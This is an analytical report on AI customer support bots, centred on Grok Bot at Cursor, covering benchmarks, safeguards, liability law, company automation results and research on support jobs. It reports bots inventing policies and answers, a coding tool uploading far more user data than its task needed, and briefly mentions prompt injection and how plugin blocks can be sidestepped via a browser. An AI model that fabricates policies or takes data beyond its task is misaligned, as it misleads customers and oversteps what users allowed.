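People post on a support forum mostly when something has gone wrong and the normal channel has failed, so the posts don't show how often support fails. Osmonbekov reported in early November that Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users. If 1% of them contacted support in a month, the company would receive 8,000 requests. A dozen forum posts could come from 160 angry customers, if the company handled 2% of those requests badly, or from 1,600, if it handled 20% badly.

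The forum could also make the service look better than it is. Some customers give up without posting, and some users say that staff removed or hid their posts. In *Cursor customer support is really bad?*, a thread from the spring, one user claimed that any discussion of money quickly disappeared. Staff closed that thread after 38 posts, explaining that it mixed too many problems and that the forum team had no access to billing systems. They also said the company was internally discussing the concerns about support.

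The complaints in that spring thread closely resemble those from after the merger. A customer who wanted to switch from annual to monthly billing, with more than $2,000 at stake, described an "endless loop" of automated or templated replies. Another user, in *Question to the Community*, reported sending 15 to 20 emails before getting a response. In May, someone in *Are the email addresses published by Cursor not manually processed?* advised customers to ask explicitly for human review, which "may take a few replies". Customers therefore had trouble reaching a person before Grok Bot was introduced, and apparently still did in September.

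Reviews elsewhere are much more positive. Gartner, a research firm that publishes reviews of business software, had 139 reviews of Cursor by July, averaging 4.5 out of 5. Service and support scored 4.3, the lowest of Gartner's four categories but still high. Business customers may have very different experiences from individuals disputing a charge. Şikayetvar, a Turkish complaints site, had three complaints about Cursor by June, too few to show anything. All these ratings also predate the merger, so they can't show whether service improved or worsened afterward.

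### How AI agents perform in tests

Controlled tests avoid the problem of self-selected complaints. One of the best known, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn, Razavi and colleagues, 2024), simulates airline and online shopping support. One language model plays a customer with a request, such as exchanging an item. The agent being tested talks to this customer, follows a written company policy and uses software tools to look up and change orders. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct result, so an agent that promises a refund but never issues it fails.

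The test also measures reliability by repeating each task. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each independent try has only about a 66% chance of getting eight in a row right (0.95⁸). In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks and succeeded on all eight tries in fewer than a quarter of the shopping tasks.

Models have improved greatly since then. A successor test, *τ²-bench* (Barres et al., 2025), includes support for a telephone company's customers, in which the agent must guide customers through steps they take themselves, such as changing a phone setting. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 98.7% on that part. At that rate, the chance of eight successes in a row is still only about 90% if failures are independent, but the result is a year old and today's models are considerably stronger.

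An agent's failures often cluster in certain kinds of task, and this affects how a company should use it. An agent that averages 95% success across 100 kinds of task might always fail on five kinds and always succeed on the rest. A support team could then send those five kinds of tickets to people. If the agent instead failed one try in 20 on every kind, the team would have to check everything or accept the errors.

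A high score also doesn't guarantee good service at a particular company. In these tests, the written policy is correct and each request has a known right answer. In the dispute over the $275, the staff's first account of what had happened was wrong, so an agent that followed it perfectly would have given the customer the wrong answer every time.

### What can go wrong when a bot can act

An agent with write actions can do more harm than one that only drafts, because it can send a customer an invented policy, as Sam did. In *Grok Bot explained*, Kira (2026) describes watching a bot make up an answer in a real customer's ticket because its search of the help documents had found nothing. Kira writes for eesel AI, which sells a competing support tool, so has reason to emphasize Grok Bot's weaknesses. But eesel's own bot has made things up too, so this failure isn't specific to Grok Bot.

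A company is more likely to notice when a bot refunds too much than when it wrongly refuses a refund. Excess refunds show up as losses in the accounts, but after a wrongful refusal the company keeps the money and the customer may simply leave. An audit that looked only at refunds the bot had issued would miss every wrongful refusal.

A support agent also needs access to private information, and software can take more than it needs. In a test in July, a coding tool from the former xAI uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of a user's data for a task that required 192 kilobytes. The tool was called Grok Build, a name Cursor later took. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) put the upload at about 26,000 times the necessary amount. Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded until then. A support bot would make the same kind of mistake if it attached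 a customer's whole account history to an email.

People can also write messages to trick an agent into doing something it shouldn't. SpaceXSI says its defenses reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

Kira's main objection is that Grok Bot has no rehearsal mode. A test run performs real work, so a team can't safely replay last month's tickets to see what the bot would have sent. SpaceXSI's support team got around this by limiting its bot to internal notes at first. Kira also quotes a support manager with 7,000 tickets a month who wanted an AI to answer only when confident and leave the rest alone. A user can tell a Grok Bot to do this, but the result depends on how well the bot can tell when it is unsure.

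### The safeguards

On 3 September, SpaceXAI announced access, network and audit controls for large companies. Approvals and Auto Review, the separate model that checks planned actions, already limited what a bot could do. The new controls let administrators stop employees from turning Auto Review off and add rules that apply to everyone's bots. For example, a support manager could require approval for every refund in the department.

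The network controls limit which websites and servers a bot can reach. A business could allow only its ticketing and payment systems, which would make customer data harder to leak. Unless an administrator sets a policy, bots can reach any site. Blocking a plugin doesn't block the service it connects to, because a bot can still open that service in its browser, according to the company's *Grok Bot security FAQ*.

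The records most useful for judging service are off by default. Audit logs cover administrative events, such as who created a bot or changed its access. Action Recording keeps a bot's actions for 90 days. To get the text of what a bot wrote, an administrator has to turn on a separate export of conversations. All three are available only on enterprise plans, so a small company with a Grok Bot in its support queue would have to rely on its ticketing system's history.

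Because a bot acts through an employee's account, a customer's ticket history may name the employee as the author of a reply the AI wrote. Kira sees this as a problem, while SpaceXSI presents it as a benefit. Both are right, because the name shows who is responsible for the bot but not whether that person ever read the message, which an investigator also needs to know.

None of these controls checks an answer's accuracy as a well-informed colleague would. A network policy won't stop a wrong refund made through an approved payment system, and Auto Review may let through a polite email containing an outdated rule. The company's own evaluations and random checks of sent replies matter more for catching these errors.

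Some of the autumn's billing confusion may now be easier to avoid. Forum staff had told customers that the dashboard didn't separate Grok Bot's paid usage from that of other products. According to the security FAQ, administrators can now see a team's spending by product.

### Who answers for a bot's mistakes?

Companies have generally had little success blaming their chatbots for wrong answers. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket, which contradicted another page on the airline's website. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it said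 implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would fit Sam's email well. If a customer had bought a second subscription because of the invented one-device policy, Cursor would have had trouble arguing that Sam alone was responsible. Utah's consumer protection law includes a similar principle that a company can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement.

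Grok Bot can now also call businesses on a subscriber's behalf to negotiate a bill or book an appointment. The subscriber is legally responsible for these calls, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). A support call may therefore take place between two AIs, with the company responsible for the one that answers and the customer for the one that calls.

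Rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI are spreading. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. In California, it has been illegal since 2019 to mislead people into thinking a bot is human in order to sell them something or influence their vote. In Utah, a business using AI must generally say so when a consumer clearly asks. Cursor's labeling of AI replies, which began after the Sam episode, addresses the same concern.

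Customers have narrower rights to reach a person. European data protection law lets people demand human intervention when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, but a refused $20 refund may well not qualify. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have let consumers ask for a person when a company uses tools such as chatbots, mainly before they sign a contract. Those rules would matter for a payment service like X Money if it operated in Europe, but they don't cover software subscriptions. A Cursor customer disputing a refund may therefore have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI, but no right to talk to a person.

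## What happened at other companies that automated support?

Two of the best-known companies to automate customer support later reversed part of what they had announced. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting people again, although its AI now does more work than before. Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 job cuts within weeks. Salesforce, which sells business software, cut its support staff by almost half and doesn't appear to have changed course. Starlink reports a high level of automation, as does Vercel, which hosts websites for programmers, but the effect on staff at both companies is unknown.

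In every case the main figures come from the company itself. Only at Commonwealth Bank did the people answering the calls successfully challenge them.

| Company | What it claimed | Who measured it | What happened to staff | What changed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | In February 2024, AI did the work of 700 full-time agents | Klarna | It paused hiring and laid off some support workers | It began hiring people again in 2025, while the AI's work grew to the equivalent of 853 agents |
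| Salesforce | By August 2025, AI handled about half of its support conversations | Salesforce | Support staff fell from 9,000 to about 5,000 | No announced reversal |
| Commonwealth Bank | In July 2025, AI had cut calls by about 2,000 a week | The bank, though the union disputed it | The bank planned to cut 45 jobs | It withdrew the cuts in August 2025 and apologized |
| Starlink | In August 2026, AI resolved over 15,000 calls a day | SpaceX | Unknown | The AI phone line opened only in April 2026 |
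| Vercel | AI resolved 87.6% of support cases alone | Vercel | Unknown | The company is aiming for nearly 100% |

### Klarna

In February 2024, Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in installments, announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. The assistant runs on OpenAI's models. According to the announcement, published in FF News as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, it did the work of 700 full-time agents, and customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. Klarna also said that customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11 and that repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

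The 700 is an estimate of how much work the AI did, although people often mistake it for a count of layoffs. If each of the 2.3 million chats had kept one person busy for 11 minutes, Klarna would have needed about 2,600 full-time workers. Support workers often handle several chats at once, and the 11 minutes may include waiting, so 700 isn't unreasonably high. But some customers probably asked the AI quick questions they would never have waited to ask a person, and those chats didn't replace anyone's work.

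In late 2024, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had stopped hiring about a year earlier, shortly before the assistant launched. Fortune (2024) reported that the total wage bill was shrinking and that he had promised employees some of the savings through faster pay rises. Klarna also laid off customer service workers, according to Customer Experience Dive, which gives no number.

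In May 2025 Siemiatkowski acknowledged that Klarna had relied too much on automation, and the company began recruiting people for customer service (Bloomberg's reporting, recounted in Hong, 2026, *‘AI rebounding’*). An analyst told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and of an AI that couldn't handle complicated questions, but Klarna reported no drop in satisfaction. Both accounts could be true, because average satisfaction can hold steady if nine in ten customers have easy questions and become slightly happier while the tenth gets much worse service.

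Klarna kept using AI for support, although people often say the company gave up on it. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the AI was doing the work of more than 853 agents and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). That is 22% more work than in February 2024. Some of the increase may reflect growth, since a larger business gets more questions even if the AI's share of them stays the same. Klarna was still growing in the third quarter of 2026, when the value of purchases made through it rose 24% in the United States and 7% elsewhere, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026).

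Klarna's return to human hiring was small by comparison. A spokesperson told Hong that the company had directly hired a "small number" of highly skilled people and needed human agents for "complex, sensitive cases". Klarna may also use support workers from outsourcing firms, who wouldn't be included in that number.

Some of the new jobs also differ from the old ones. Klarna has tested a system in which people log in to work when demand is high, much like Uber drivers, and has recruited some of them from its own customers, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. These recruits already know the product. Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026) describes the system as a way to offer worse terms of employment. A laid-off agent who had a regular salary might not consider this getting the job back.

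### Salesforce

Salesforce sells Agentforce, a set of AI agents for customer service, and uses it to support its own customers. In August 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had reduced the support staff "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000", a cut of about 44%. *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that the AI had held about 1.5 million conversations with customers, and that people had held about as many over the same period. Benioff said the satisfaction scores were nearly identical.

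These figures are reasonably consistent. If the number of conversations stays the same, AI handles half of them, and people work at the same pace, a team of 9,000 shrinks to 4,500. Salesforce kept about 5,000 people, which makes sense if the AI handled the easier half. But the match could be a coincidence. Customers may have started asking more questions once they could get instant answers, in which case the AI replaced less human work than its 1.5 million conversations suggest.

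The number of people who lost their jobs at Salesforce may be much lower than the fall of 4,000. According to CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds*, the company has linked its gains from automation to attrition, meaning that people leave and it doesn't replace them.

AlgeriaTech reported that Salesforce cut another 133 jobs in August 2026, mostly in engineering, and did not mention AI in its official filing. A year after Benioff's remarks, the company had not announced a return to its former support staffing. Salesforce is therefore the strongest example here of a large cut that lasted, though the evidence comes from the company itself, which has an obvious commercial interest. Benioff called Salesforce "customer zero" for its own product, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer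 support*, and SpaceXSI similarly uses its support team to advertise Grok Bot.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its customer inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, as People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reported.

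Its employees disagreed. They told the union that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, a few days before the next hearing, the bank withdrew the 45 cuts. It told Information Age that it had wrongly decided it no longer needed the jobs. The affected workers could stay, move to another position at the bank or leave.

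The bank and the union may both have been right about the calls. The number of people a call center needs depends on how many calls are left for employees to answer. If the bot handled 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more than before, employees would have had 1,000 more to answer.

Even if calls had really fallen by 2,000 a week, that would probably not have justified cutting 45 jobs. At ten minutes each, those calls take 333 hours, which is the work of about nine people on a 38-hour week. Allowing 30% of each shift for breaks and waiting raises that to 12 or 13. With the same allowance, the calls would have had to last about 36 minutes each to occupy 45 workers, but a bot usually takes over the short, simple calls first. The bank may have based the cuts on a forecast that the bot would handle many more calls later.

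### Starlink and the telephone

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, began connecting callers to a Grok voice assistant in April 2026. The assistant identifies itself as an AI at the start of the call, helps with faults, and can open accounts and take orders, according to Tech Newsday's *SpaceX rolls out Grok AI voice assistant for Starlink customer support* (2026). Callers who want a person can arrange a callback. Starlink had no phone line until 2024 and relied heavily on online tickets before then, so Grok probably saved it from hiring a large phone team rather than replacing one. The number of people who work on Starlink support is unknown.

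In August SpaceXAI wrote that Grok Voice was used to "resolve" over 15,000 support and sales calls a day. According to the post, which 24/7 Wall St. reproduced, the AI also shipped replacement hardware and fulfilled over 3,000 orders a week across calls and chat. "Resolve" is probably too strong, since by the company's account only 60% of Starlink's calls end without a transfer to a person.

Even the 60% could be too high because of the callbacks. If a caller asks for a person and the AI schedules a callback, the call ends without a transfer. Starlink may count that caller among the 60%, although a person still has to solve the problem.

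Starlink belongs to the same company as the SpaceXSI support team, but its results are weak evidence about that team's work. An AI answering an email can search logs for five minutes without the customer noticing, but on the phone even a few seconds of silence is awkward, and callers are impatient. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 American adults for Parloa, a company that sells AI customer service agents, in which more than half said they would give an automated system only three minutes.

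Live conversation also removes a safeguard, because nobody can approve each sentence of a phone call before the caller hears it. SpaceXSI's support team could begin by letting its bot write internal notes and having people approve every reply. On a call, a company can still require approval for actions, such as shipping a new dish, but a wrong explanation reaches the customer immediately.

Some of the evidence needed to diagnose a hardware fault is at the customer's home. Data from the dish may show a weak signal, but the cause could be a damaged cable or a tree that has grown to block the dish, and the AI may need the caller to check. If the diagnosis is wrong, the company may ship equipment the customer didn't need, and the customer may wait days to find out that it hasn't helped. Software faults are easier to investigate because the AI can read the code and sometimes reproduce the fault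 itself.

One advantage of hardware is that success is easier to check. Starlink can see whether a dish has come back online without asking the customer, whereas a software company often can't tell whether a customer who stopped writing was satisfied.

Automating a phone call may also save more labor than automating a ticket, because someone has to be free when the phone rings, while a ticket can wait until morning. If calls last eight minutes, 15,000 calls a day take 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour shifts with no gaps between calls. A real call center would need considerably more people to cover the busy hours.

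### Vercel

Vercel resembles Cursor much more closely. Its customers are mostly programmers, and they often ask technical questions, such as why a new version of their website failed to build. *Vercel's AI Support Hits 87.6% Autonomous Resolution*, a blog post on gu-log, quotes an X post by Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, saying that AI was resolving 87.6% of support cases autonomously, an all-time high. The figure is the company's own and describes a peak, so the average could be lower.

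Rauch added that customers "truly love" the system and that when the AI can't help, it fills in the ticket form for them. Customers therefore seem to talk to the AI before they open a ticket, which makes it hard to tell from the 87.6% how much work the AI saves. Suppose 500 customers a week used to open tickets, while another 500 searched the documentation or gave up. Now all 1,000 ask the AI, which resolves 876 of their questions, and the other 124 become tickets. The resolution rate is 87.6%, but the number of tickets that people handle has fallen by about 75%, from 500 to 124.

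If SpaceXSI's AI matched Vercel's rate on tickets, and AI had previously closed less than about 66% of them, SpaceXSI's staff could handle the reported increase without working any faster. Vercel's result therefore makes SpaceXSI's claim more believable, but it doesn't show that SpaceXSI has reached that rate.

Rauch believes AI can eventually resolve nearly every "legitimate" case. He wants to improve the agent and its evaluations, and to fix the faults and confusing designs that make people contact support. By March 2026, Cursor's support team was already using AI to help fix such problems.

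### How many companies have cut support staff?

The best surveys on this question come from the research firm Gartner, because it has repeatedly asked customer service managers rather than employers in general. In March 2025, it polled 163 leaders, and 95% planned to keep human agents (Gartner, 2025). That October, it surveyed 321 leaders. 20% had reduced staff because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and handled more customers (Gartner, 2025).

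Gartner surveyed another 275 leaders in July and August 2026, and 21% had cut staff because of AI. With samples this small, a difference of one percentage point could easily be chance. The companies that made cuts had reduced their staff by an average of 16.7% over 18 months (Gibson, 2026, *AI's effect on customer service headcount*). Averaged across all the companies surveyed, including those that cut nobody, the reduction was about 3.5%. This average gives small and large teams equal weight, so it isn't an estimate of the share of jobs lost.

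More cuts may be coming. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 leaders and found that 31% had made AI-related layoffs or planned to by the end of March 2027. But such plans are unreliable while the technology keeps changing, and 85% of the leaders were giving their human agents wider responsibilities.

Hiring freezes are much more common than dismissals. In the 2026 survey, 45% of leaders reported a freeze and 20% reported forced reductions. SpaceXSI's claim that it handled more work without hiring is therefore fairly ordinary for the industry, although an increase of 175% is unusual.

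Some companies are also rehiring. In the same survey, 7% had brought back workers after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to within 18 months. If all of the 7% had cut staff because of AI, a third of the companies that made such cuts have already reversed them at least in part. Gartner (2026) predicted in February that half of the companies that cut staff because of AI would rehire by 2027.

That forecast is less encouraging for workers than it sounds, because a company that cuts 100 jobs and refills five would count as rehiring. In a later forecast that counts workers instead of companies, Gartner (2026) expects that employers in all industries will rehire only 30% of the employees they dismissed and replaced with AI by 2029.

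Surveys that cover every occupation, not just customer support, report more reversals. The recruitment firm Robert Half found in July 2026 that 32% of American hiring managers whose organizations had eliminated jobs because of AI later restored the same or similar ones, according to Hong. In February, Careerminds, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs, surveyed 600 human resources staff who had taken part in layoffs during the previous year. Huxiu reported that 35.6% of the companies that had made AI layoffs had refilled more than half of the jobs. Both firms do more business when employers rethink their staffing.

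One widely reported survey result is hard to believe. In a survey by SHL, which sells employee assessments, 19.1% of American respondents said they had personally been replaced by AI and then asked to return. That share of the roughly 160 million U.S. workers would be about 30 million people. According to the same article by Hong, employers announced only about 121,000 job cuts that they attributed to AI in the first ten months of 2026. Many layoffs go unannounced, but that can't plausibly explain so large a difference.

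### Which cuts last, and where SpaceXSI fits

The clearest way for a company to end up reversing job cuts is to make them before the work has disappeared. Commonwealth Bank announced its cuts while employees were working overtime. Salesforce seems to have reduced its staff more gradually, as AI took over conversations and people left. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, told Gibson that companies fall into a "cut fast, rehire later" trap when they act on expected gains. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of the 275 leaders had received the return they expected from AI.

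Klarna fits this explanation only partly. It stopped hiring before its assistant launched, but within a month of launch the AI was handling two-thirds of chats. Klarna had trouble with the remaining cases and with customers who wanted a person. *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (Davison, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers in which 50% said AI made service easier, but 87% said companies that use it must offer a way to reach a human. A company can successfully automate most of its support and still need more support staff than its resolution rate suggests.

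SpaceXSI, like Vercel, has several advantages over Klarna and Commonwealth Bank in automating support. Many of its customers are programmers who can describe a fault precisely and paste in the error message. They write instead of calling, so the bot has time to investigate and a person can check its reply. The company also owns its products' source code, so its AI can trace a fault to its cause and help fix it for everyone.

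But the complaints on Cursor's forum were mostly about bills, credits and refunds. Being a programmer doesn't help much in a dispute over whether the company owes you $275. These disputes are more like the cases Klarna brought people back to handle. SpaceXSI's source code may not settle them if the company's staff disagree about the billing rules.

SpaceXSI's fast growth makes its automation easier to sustain, because the company can save money by hiring more slowly and doesn't have to dismiss anyone. If the bots turn out worse than expected, it will still have its experienced staff, whereas Commonwealth Bank would have lost some of its own.

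Growth would also make a reversal very hard to detect. When Commonwealth Bank restored 45 jobs, everyone knew which jobs they were. If SpaceXSI advertised for 45 support workers next spring, it could reasonably attribute the hiring to customer growth, and nobody outside the company could tell whether the bots had fallen short. Because SpaceXSI sells Grok Bot, it would have little reason to disclose that they had.

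## What does research say about AI and support jobs?

AI can make support workers more productive, especially beginners, and American employers have hired fewer young people for jobs like customer service since late 2022. Researchers haven't found a large fall in total employment, and they don't yet know how many support jobs AI has removed. SpaceXSI's account of growing without hiring fits the pattern of slower recruitment, but one company's avoided hires don't by themselves show that there are fewer jobs overall.

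### Four things that can happen to a job

Suppose a support team has 100 people and AI takes over the work of 20 of them. If customers are sending 20% more requests, the company can keep all 100 people and avoid hiring 20 more. If requests are flat and 20 people resign during the year, it can leave their jobs unfilled. If requests are flat but hardly anyone resigns, it has to dismiss people to save money. It can also keep everyone and change what they do, for instance by having 20 people check the AI's replies.

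| Outcome | Team size afterward | What official statistics record |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided hire | 100 instead of 120 | Nothing, because the job never existed |
| Unreplaced departure | 80 instead of 100 | An ordinary resignation and lower employment |
| Dismissal | 80 instead of 100 | A layoff, often without a stated cause |
| Changed job | 100, as before | Usually nothing, unless the job title or pay changes |

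A company ends up with 20 fewer support jobs than it would have had without AI whether it avoids hiring 20 people, doesn't replace 20 who leave, or dismisses 20. Layoff counts include only the dismissals. SpaceXSI says it avoided hiring, so layoff figures can't confirm or refute its claim. Researchers have to compare hiring and total employment with estimates of what both would have been without AI.

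### What an AI assistant did for support agents

The best-known study of AI in customer support is *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied a company that sold business software and supported its customers by chat, mostly with agents in the Philippines. An AI assistant read each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore.

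The company gave the assistant to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. If everyone had received it in the same week, easier tickets that month could have looked like an effect of the AI.

*Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in software management, describes a study of 5,179 support agents. Agents resolved about 14% more issues an hour on average when they used an AI assistant. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also gives the 14% figure. Beginners and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced barely changed. Customers were also friendlier, and fewer agents quit.

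These results are dated because the agents used the assistant in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Today's models are far more capable, and many companies let them answer customers directly. The study still helps explain who gains when AI helps a person.

Beginners seem to have gained most because the assistant passed on what better agents already knew. It had learned from past conversations which replies tended to solve a problem, so a new agent could use an answer that had taken a colleague years to work out.

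A later field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, had less encouraging results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that AI improved agents' conversations with customers but did not help them resolve more problems, and that it disrupted the work of the best agents. The 14% gain in one company's technical support may therefore not be repeated elsewhere.

AI assistance can make beginners better value for an employer. Suppose an expert agent resolves 50 tickets a week and a beginner resolves 30. If AI raises the beginner's output by 34% and doesn't change the expert's, the beginner now resolves about 40, or 80% as many as the expert instead of 60%. A company that pays beginners two-thirds of an expert's salary would then switch from preferring experts to preferring beginners.

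Full automation can use the same knowledge to replace beginners instead of helping them. Once software can write good replies to common questions, a company may decide to send them without having anyone read them first. Common tickets are the first to be automated, and they are also the ones beginners can handle. If the AI takes 80 of every 100 tickets and the other 20 need someone with years of experience, the company has little reason to hire a beginner at any salary.

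AI that only assists support agents can still reduce the number of jobs. A team that resolves 14% more tickets an hour needs about 12% fewer hours for the same number of tickets. The staff keep their jobs only if the company has more work for them or chooses to improve its service.

### Hiring in the United States

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other employers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month.

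Researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do. Customer service representatives are the second-largest occupation in the most exposed group, after chief executives. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes several studies that combine such exposure scores with employment data. The scores measure what AI could affect, so a highly exposed occupation may include many workplaces that hardly use it.

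Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% even in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other three.

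The gap came from hiring, not dismissals. After 2022, young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose their positions, as did other young workers. The pattern suggests that employers were mostly avoiding new hires or leaving vacancies unfilled.

Customer service seems to follow the same pattern. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, employment of older customer service representatives stayed fairly stable or kept growing while employment of young ones fell. The way people use AI in this occupation may help explain the difference. In recent data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude, customer service was among the occupations where users most often handed over a whole task instead of working on it with the AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where this kind of use was common. There was no similar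 decline where people mainly used AI to learn, check or improve their own work.

The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations. Exposed jobs tend to employ more graduates, whose prospects may have worsened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. In the longer-running sample that the researchers prefer for comparing earlier trends, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to 9 points. However, this adjustment may be too strong if AI is good at the things people learn in college.

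Education is a less convincing explanation for support jobs, because many of them don't require a degree. Young workers also lost ground in exposed occupations with few graduates, where the gap extended to workers up to age 30. A few years of experience may protect a support worker less than an accountant.

A more serious problem is that ADP's clients may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for the youngest workers was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and a 2-point gap could be due to chance. The gap has widened since 2024, so newer Census data may show it more clearly. ADP's clients are larger than average, and the study's main sample leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period.

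Remote work is another possible cause of the fall in young hires, and support is easy to do from home. New employees may learn less when they work away from their colleagues, which would make companies more reluctant to hire beginners. Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link between AI exposure and fewer young hires. The results seem to differ because the data differ, and the disagreement isn't settled.

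Comparing companies that adopted AI with those that didn't gives better evidence of whether AI caused a change in hiring. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) made this comparison using résumés and job ads covering 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate AI into its business. Junior hiring at these firms slowed sharply from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing, according to AI World's summary. But firms that advertise for AI specialists differ from others in many ways, and some may have already been planning to hire fewer juniors. AI models were also still weak in early 2023, so the slowdown began a little early for AI to have replaced many people.

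### The 1.5 million missing jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covers all white-collar work. There are now about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than the roughly 33.4 million there would be if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, quote the researchers as saying that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

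That can't mean only avoided hires, because white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and choosing not to add jobs doesn't reduce employment. If dismissals weren't the main cause, many people must have left jobs that their employers didn't refill. Even if employment had stayed at its April 2023 level, the shortfall would be about 800,000.

The number of missing jobs, like SpaceXSI's figure of 200, depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The researchers based their estimate on the pre-pandemic trend. That assumption is at least public, so others can test different ones. The researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the missing jobs.

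Their data on job advertisements also suggest an effect on beginners. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. In the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed. The drop is modest, and job advertisements are an imperfect measure because companies sometimes post jobs they don't fill.

### France and Canada

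According to the French Treasury's report *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), some trends could be linked to the arrival of AI. But researchers can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and companies' use of it remains modest.

The link between AI and lower hiring looks weaker in Canada than in the United States. In November 2026, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reported the same conclusion. Young people were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider problem in the Canadian economy.

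An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, had similar results. Employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Mehdi and Frenette, who wrote the study, warned that trade tensions with the United States, rapid population changes and the aftermath of the pandemic made these trends hard to interpret. The Bank of Canada has found one worrying sign: unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are having more and more trouble finding work. This would fit a job market in which employers rarely dismiss or hire anyone.

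Canadian data are a useful check on the American results. If hiring of young people falls across all jobs, a study that looks only at jobs exposed to AI will overstate AI's effect. The American payroll study avoids this by comparing more and less exposed jobs. AI may have affected the two countries differently, but the ADP sample may also exaggerate the American effect.

### Official projections and outsourcing

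The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of customer service representatives, roughly 2.8 million in 2024, to fall by about 5% by 2034. It published that projection in 2025, before most of the developments described here, and it generally assumes that new technology will spread gradually.

Support jobs could decline much faster than the Bureau expects. If the average cut of about 3.5% in Gartner's 2026 survey applied to all 2.8 million jobs, 98,000 would disappear in 18 months, about two-thirds of the decline the Bureau expects over ten years. The comparison is rough because the average doesn't account for team size or hiring at growing companies.

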